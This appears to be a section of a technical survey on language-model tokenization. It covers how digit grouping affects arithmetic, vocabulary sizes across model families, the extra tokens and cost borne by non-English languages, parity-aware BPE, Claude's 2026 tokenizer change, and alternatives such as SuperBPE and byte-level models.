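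With left-hand grouping, the two numbers still line up with each other, but their sum has one more digit, which shifts its token boundaries by one place. The first groups add up to 987 + 123 + 1 = 1,111, but only three of those four digits fit in the first token of the answer. The fourth goes into the second token with two digits from the middle group.

Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction of digit grouping affects arithmetic, using 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. They added commas, as in 8,302,080, to force grouping from the right, since the tokenizer never joins digits and commas. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

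Dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators placed every three digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens don't explain it either.

A larger test used 1,300 problems. When the sum was longer than both numbers, as in the example above, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right without commas. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the token boundaries stop matching, was wrong. When the sum was no longer than the longer number, accuracy was about 94%, even though most of those problems added numbers of different lengths, whose token boundaries don't line up. The errors came more from the shift in boundaries between the question and the answer than from misaligned columns.

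GPT-3.5 could also correct the problem by inserting the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less.

### Digit rules in newer models

Singh and Strouse said that retraining GPT-3.5 with a different tokenizer would settle which rule is best, but they couldn't do it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann ran a small version of this experiment in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). They trained otherwise identical four-layer models to add three-digit numbers, using either one token per digit or one token per number. They also trained models that read numbers one way and wrote them the other.

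The models that output single digits learned quickly and reliably, however the question was tokenized. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the training signal explains the difference, because a model that outputs 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and an error doesn't show which digit was wrong. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than their training curves do. The best run with single digits throughout scored 100% and the best with whole numbers throughout scored 85.3%, but the best runs of both mixed versions scored about 99%.

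Addition is easier for a model when numbers are written backwards, units first, because each carry is known before it is needed. Ordinary models write the leading digit first and have to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined this in Gemma and Mistral, which tokenize numbers as single digits. While these models were producing the hundreds digit of a sum, their internal activations held some information about the tens digit but little about the units. The paper concludes that the models look about one digit ahead, which would fail when a carry runs through several columns. Llama 3 has to produce three digits as one token, and its activations held information about all three.

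Developers still haven't settled on one rule:

| Digit rule | Encodings and models |
|---|---|
| Any length, merged by frequency | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| Up to three digits, from the left | cl100k_base, o200k_base, OpenAI's open models of 2025, Llama 3 |
| One digit per token | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |

Giving each digit its own token avoids the shifted token boundaries but makes numbers up to three times as long in tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were consistently better at arithmetic with single-digit tokens.

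It is less certain how much the choice still matters for the strongest models. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls number tokenization a "persistent bottleneck", but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024. Singh and Strouse found a smaller effect in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, although it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. A model that writes out its working or runs a program doesn't need to add long numbers in a single step. Comparisons between models rarely account for the digit rule. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that about 10% reported how the models split numbers, while 69% compared models with different rules without mentioning the difference.

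Letter-counting errors come from the same loss of information. To count letters or reverse words, a model must have learned how its tokens are spelled. The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization* describes tests of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which counting accuracy varied by up to 80% depending on how the text was split. Separating the letters with spaces or commas improved accuracy by 13 to 40%. Zhang, Cao and You, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out another difficulty. These models perform a fixed number of steps per token, but counting items one at a time takes more steps for a longer list. Writing out a running count provides those extra steps, but the model still needs to know the letters.

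## Larger vocabularies and the cost of languages, 2022 to 2026

GPT-2's tokenizer can encode any text, but it learned its merges from mostly English web pages, so most other languages need more tokens for the same content. Once OpenAI and its competitors sold access to their models by the token, text in those languages also cost more to process. OpenAI has since doubled the size of its vocabulary twice and rewritten the splitting pattern.

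In December 2022 OpenAI published its tokenizers as *tiktoken*, an open-source library. Each encoding in the library consists of a merge list, a splitting pattern and a few special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text.

| Encoding | Tokens | First used | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | 50,257 | 2019 | GPT-2 |
| r50k_base | 50,257 | 2020 | GPT-3 |
| p50k_base | 50,281 | 2021 | Codex, later versions of GPT-3 |
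| cl100k_base | about 100,000 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
| o200k_base | about 200,000 | 2024 | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 |
| o200k_harmony | 201,088 | 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models |

The first two are the same vocabulary under different names. The 24 extra tokens in p50k_base stand for runs of spaces, so indented program code takes far fewer tokens. The exact size of o200k_harmony comes from Modal, a cloud computing company. That vocabulary has the same ordinary tokens as o200k_base, plus about a thousand places for markers that structure a conversation.

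OpenAI hasn't confirmed which encoding GPT-6 uses. Willison (2026) reports a test by the programmer William Liu, who sent 31 texts to three GPT-6 models and four models from the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 series. Each text produced the same token count on all seven models, for a total of 44,794 tokens. A different vocabulary would almost certainly have changed at least one count, so GPT-6 very probably still uses o200k_base.

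Larger vocabularies became practical because models grew. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with 10,000 numbers per embedding takes 2 billion parameters. That is 0.2% of a trillion-parameter model, whereas embeddings make up about a third of the smallest GPT-2's parameters.

Some text takes more tokens with a larger vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in r50k_base but six in cl100k_base and o200k_base. "2 + 2 = 4" goes from five to seven because the newer splitting patterns no longer attach a space to the digit after it.

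### Which models use byte-level BPE

Most model families with a published tokenizer now use byte-level BPE. The list in *tiktoken 3.7.1*, an independent reimplementation of OpenAI's library, covers eight companies:

| Tokenizer | Model families |
|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | OpenAI's GPT models, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek V3 to V4, Qwen 2.5 and 3, newer Mistral models, Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2 |
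| SentencePiece | Google's Gemma, Llama 1 and 2, early Mistral models |
| Not published | Current Claude models |

SentencePiece is a Google program that learns vocabularies from raw text. It can also use BPE, but it starts from characters. The models in the table use single bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. Google has said that Gemma 3 shares its tokenizer with Gemini 2.0, but that doesn't show which tokenizer Gemini 4 uses. A Hacker News user noted in July 2026 that Anthropic's free token-counting service for Claude doesn't show where the text is split.

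Several of these vocabularies extend OpenAI's. Meta built Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary from 100,000 tokens in *tiktoken* and 28,000 new ones for languages other than English. Alibaba started from cl100k_base for Qwen and added Chinese words. Developers also tend to keep the same vocabulary from one model generation to the next. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 reuse their predecessors' vocabularies and add new special tokens.

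Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both split text with a pattern similar to cl100k_base's, according to *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026). That pattern ignores case in English contractions, which fixed GPT-2's inconsistent treatment of "how's" and "HOW'S" but introduced a new mistake. If a quotation in single quotation marks begins with "Does", the pattern matches the opening mark and the D as a contraction, as in "I'd", and leaves "oes" as a separate piece.

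### Why the same sentence takes more tokens

The text used to learn the merges has the largest effect on how many tokens a language needs. A language that makes up 0.1% of that text gets few merges, so its words stay split into small fragments.

The number of bytes per character adds to this. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and a Hindi or Burmese letter three. For Hindi, BPE has to use merges to rebuild single letters from their bytes before it can combine letters into words.

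Splitting rules can then block merges that the frequencies would have justified. The Hindi word for "Hindi", हिन्दी, consists of three letters and three signs. Two of the signs are vowels, and the third removes the vowel that the letter before it would otherwise carry. Unicode classes all three as marks, not letters. The three published patterns split the word like this, with a dotted circle where a sign has lost its letter:

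| Pattern | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ह, ◌ि, न, ◌्, द, ◌ी | 6 |
| cl100k_base | ह, ◌िन, ◌्द, ◌ी | 4 |
| o200k_base | हिन्दी | 1 |

In Hindi text, GPT-2's letter rule stops at every combining mark, and its symbol rule matches the mark alone. The word rule in cl100k_base lets a run of letters include one preceding character that isn't a letter, digit or line break. This is useful for spaces and opening brackets, but it also attaches a Hindi mark to the letter after it, although the mark belongs to the letter before. A mark at the end of a word has no letter after it, so it stays alone. In o200k_base, OpenAI added combining marks to the characters that can form a word.

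No merge can cross a split, so a word needs at least as many tokens as it has pieces. GPT-2 splits this 18-byte word into 6 pieces, so the word takes between 6 and 18 tokens, however much Hindi the training text contained. With o200k_base, it could be a single token.

### The studies of 2023

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared token counts across languages on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences translated into 200 languages. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Portuguese took about 1.9 times as many tokens as English, Bulgarian 5.5 times, Burmese 17 times and Shan, another language of Myanmar, almost 19 times.

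With cl100k_base, the ratio fell to about 1.5 for Portuguese and 2.6 for Bulgarian, but only to 12 for Burmese and 15 for Shan. Doubling the vocabulary mainly helped languages that already had lower ratios. Models that read characters or bytes also showed gaps of more than four to one between some languages, so dropping the merges doesn't eliminate the disparity.

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues ran standard tests through OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results. These speakers also tended to live in regions where the service was already less affordable.

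Both studies describe tokenizers that OpenAI has since replaced in its main models. When it introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI published token counts for one greeting in 20 languages. Dividing by the English counts gives the ratios in the last two columns:

| Language | cl100k_base | o200k_base | Ratio to English before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| French | 31 | 28 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
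| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

These improvements are large, but they were measured on only one sentence, in languages OpenAI chose, which do not include Burmese or Shan. A comment next to the o200k_base pattern in OpenAI's code says that tokens could have been allocated more efficiently across languages.

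OpenAI counts 14 tokens for the nine-character Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう in r50k_base, 9 in cl100k_base and 8 in o200k_base. All three encodings still split 誕, the first character of 誕生日 ("birthday"), into two tokens that each hold only part of its bytes. In o200k_base the other two characters, 生日, form a single token. On their own they mean "birthday" in Chinese, so this merge probably came from Chinese text.

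### Price, context and accuracy

At a fixed price per token, a text with three times as many tokens costs three times as much to send. Answers cost more in the same proportion, and they take longer because the model produces them one token at a time.

A model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. The first version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens. At Petrov and colleagues' ratio for Burmese, that window held only as much text in Burmese as 700 tokens would hold in English. Windows of a million tokens have made this less of a problem for ordinary documents, but not for large collections.

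The effect of tokenization on accuracy is harder to measure. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower where words took more tokens, in every model and subject. The gaps between languages were smaller in models that reason before they answer. Languages with long token sequences usually also have little training text, so this correlation can't show how much of the lower accuracy is due to tokenization.

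Ali, Fromm and colleagues trained 24 models of 2.6 billion parameters with different tokenizers to isolate the tokenizer's effect in *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training* (2023). An English-centred tokenizer made models of several European languages perform much worse and raised training costs by up to 68%. OpenAI had suspected a similar effect in GPT-3's Romanian translations. The experiment covers only European languages and small models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for Hindi or in a current frontier model.

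### Parity-aware BPE

Adding more text in neglected languages before learning the merges is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't guarantee any particular result. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Sennrich, changed the merge rule itself in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*. Instead of counting pairs over the whole training text, their version works in three steps:

1. Measure how many tokens each language currently needs for the same translated content.
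2. Take the language that needs the most, and find the most frequent pair in its text.
3. Add that merge to the shared list, apply it to all languages, and start again.

The result is an ordinary merge list, so the finished tokenizer runs exactly like any other. Token counts became much more even across languages, overall compression hardly changed, and models trained with the new vocabularies did about as well on standard tests.

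The overall loss is small because, after 100,000 merges, another English merge saves few tokens, while the next merge for a language still split into bytes can save many. Texts in the languages that were best served before take slightly more tokens. The method also needs training text labelled by language and translations for the comparison, which are hard to find for the smallest languages. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy suggests that the main benefits are in price and context length.

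### Claude Opus 4.7

A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens is not always better. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 with one that produces more. It announced that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content, and kept the price per token the same.

Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured a larger increase on Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. The prompt went from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF took only 1.08 times as many tokens.

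*opus 4.7* (2026), a blogger's comparison of 53 languages, found that English prose took 31% more tokens than before, program code 22% more and names such as getUserByEmail 51% more. The counts for Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean didn't change. The gap between English and these languages narrowed only because English now takes more tokens, which is a good reason to look at absolute counts as well as ratios.

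Anthropic said it changed the tokenizer because the new one "improves how the model processes text". It published no experiment that isolates the tokenizer's effect, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Shorter tokens could plausibly help because they occur more often in training, which gives them better-trained embeddings, and because a model does more computation on a text split into more tokens. The blogger guessed that Anthropic had removed long English tokens from the vocabulary, perhaps to make room for images and audio. A stricter splitting rule would also split names like getUserByEmail into more tokens, and token counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

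The total bill also depends on how much the model writes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 used its tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 on an internal coding test, despite the new tokenizer. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that, except for short prompts, costs rose by 12 to 27% when customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, moved from 4.6 to 4.7.

Later Claude models kept the new tokenizer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* states that Fable 5 and 5.1 both use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7, and puts the increase over older models at roughly 30%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, uses the same tokenizer as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

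Prices per token are hard to compare between companies because the same text can take a different number of tokens with each tokenizer. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 post by Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, gives counts for one file of code. The file took 681 tokens with GPT-5's tokenizer, 718 with Grok 4.5's, 788 with Gemini 3 Flash's, 898 with Claude's old tokenizer and 1,178 with Claude's new one.

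### Merging across spaces

*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) goes in the opposite direction and makes tokens longer. Under GPT-2's splitting pattern, "by the way" can never be one token, although people use it like a single word. SuperBPE learns most of the vocabulary in the usual way, then lets the remaining merges cross spaces. In the paper's best model, the switch comes after the first 180,000 of 200,000 vocabulary tokens. The order matters because the vocabulary needs words and word parts before common phrases start to take up entries.

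With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, SuperBPE encoded the same text in up to 33% fewer tokens than BPE. Liu, Hayase and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter models with different tokenizers but the same size, vocabulary size and training compute. The SuperBPE model scored 4.0 percentage points higher on average across 30 tests, including 8.2 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and needed 27% less compute to run. Part of the gain may come from training on more text, since longer tokens let a model process more text with the same compute.

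A controlled experiment favours fewer tokens, while Anthropic chose more. The two results are compatible because the choice of which strings become tokens matters as well as the number of tokens.

### Reading bytes directly

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta researchers Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no fixed vocabulary of text fragments. It groups bytes into patches of varying length as it reads. A small model first estimates how uncertain the next byte is:

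H(i) = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

Here p(b) is the probability that byte i has the value b, given the bytes before it, and the sum covers all 256 values. A new patch starts when H(i) exceeds a set threshold. The first letter of a word is usually harder to predict than the last few, so patches often begin where words do. One small network turns each patch into a list of numbers, a large network processes those lists, and another small network turns the output back into bytes. The large network runs once per patch instead of once per byte, which avoids most of the computation that made byte models impractical in 2019.

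Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer with a Llama 3 model trained with the same amount of compute. It averaged 61.1% over seven tests, against 60.0% for Llama 3, though it was slightly behind on MMLU. On a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation it scored 54.1%, against 27.5% for Llama 3, as expected of a model that receives the letters. It also translated better from many less common languages. Longer patches can cut the computation needed to run the model by up to half, but they lower its scores slightly.

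Byte models still process more bytes for some scripts than for others, and the small model that sets the patch boundaries is trained on text with its own mix of languages. Meta's comparison also stops at 8 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model.

No deployed frontier model is publicly known to use SuperBPE or read bytes directly. GPT-6's token counts match those of models that use o200k_base, and the newer open models in the table above have ordinary byte-level BPE vocabularies. Outsiders can't check Claude because Anthropic publishes only token counts.
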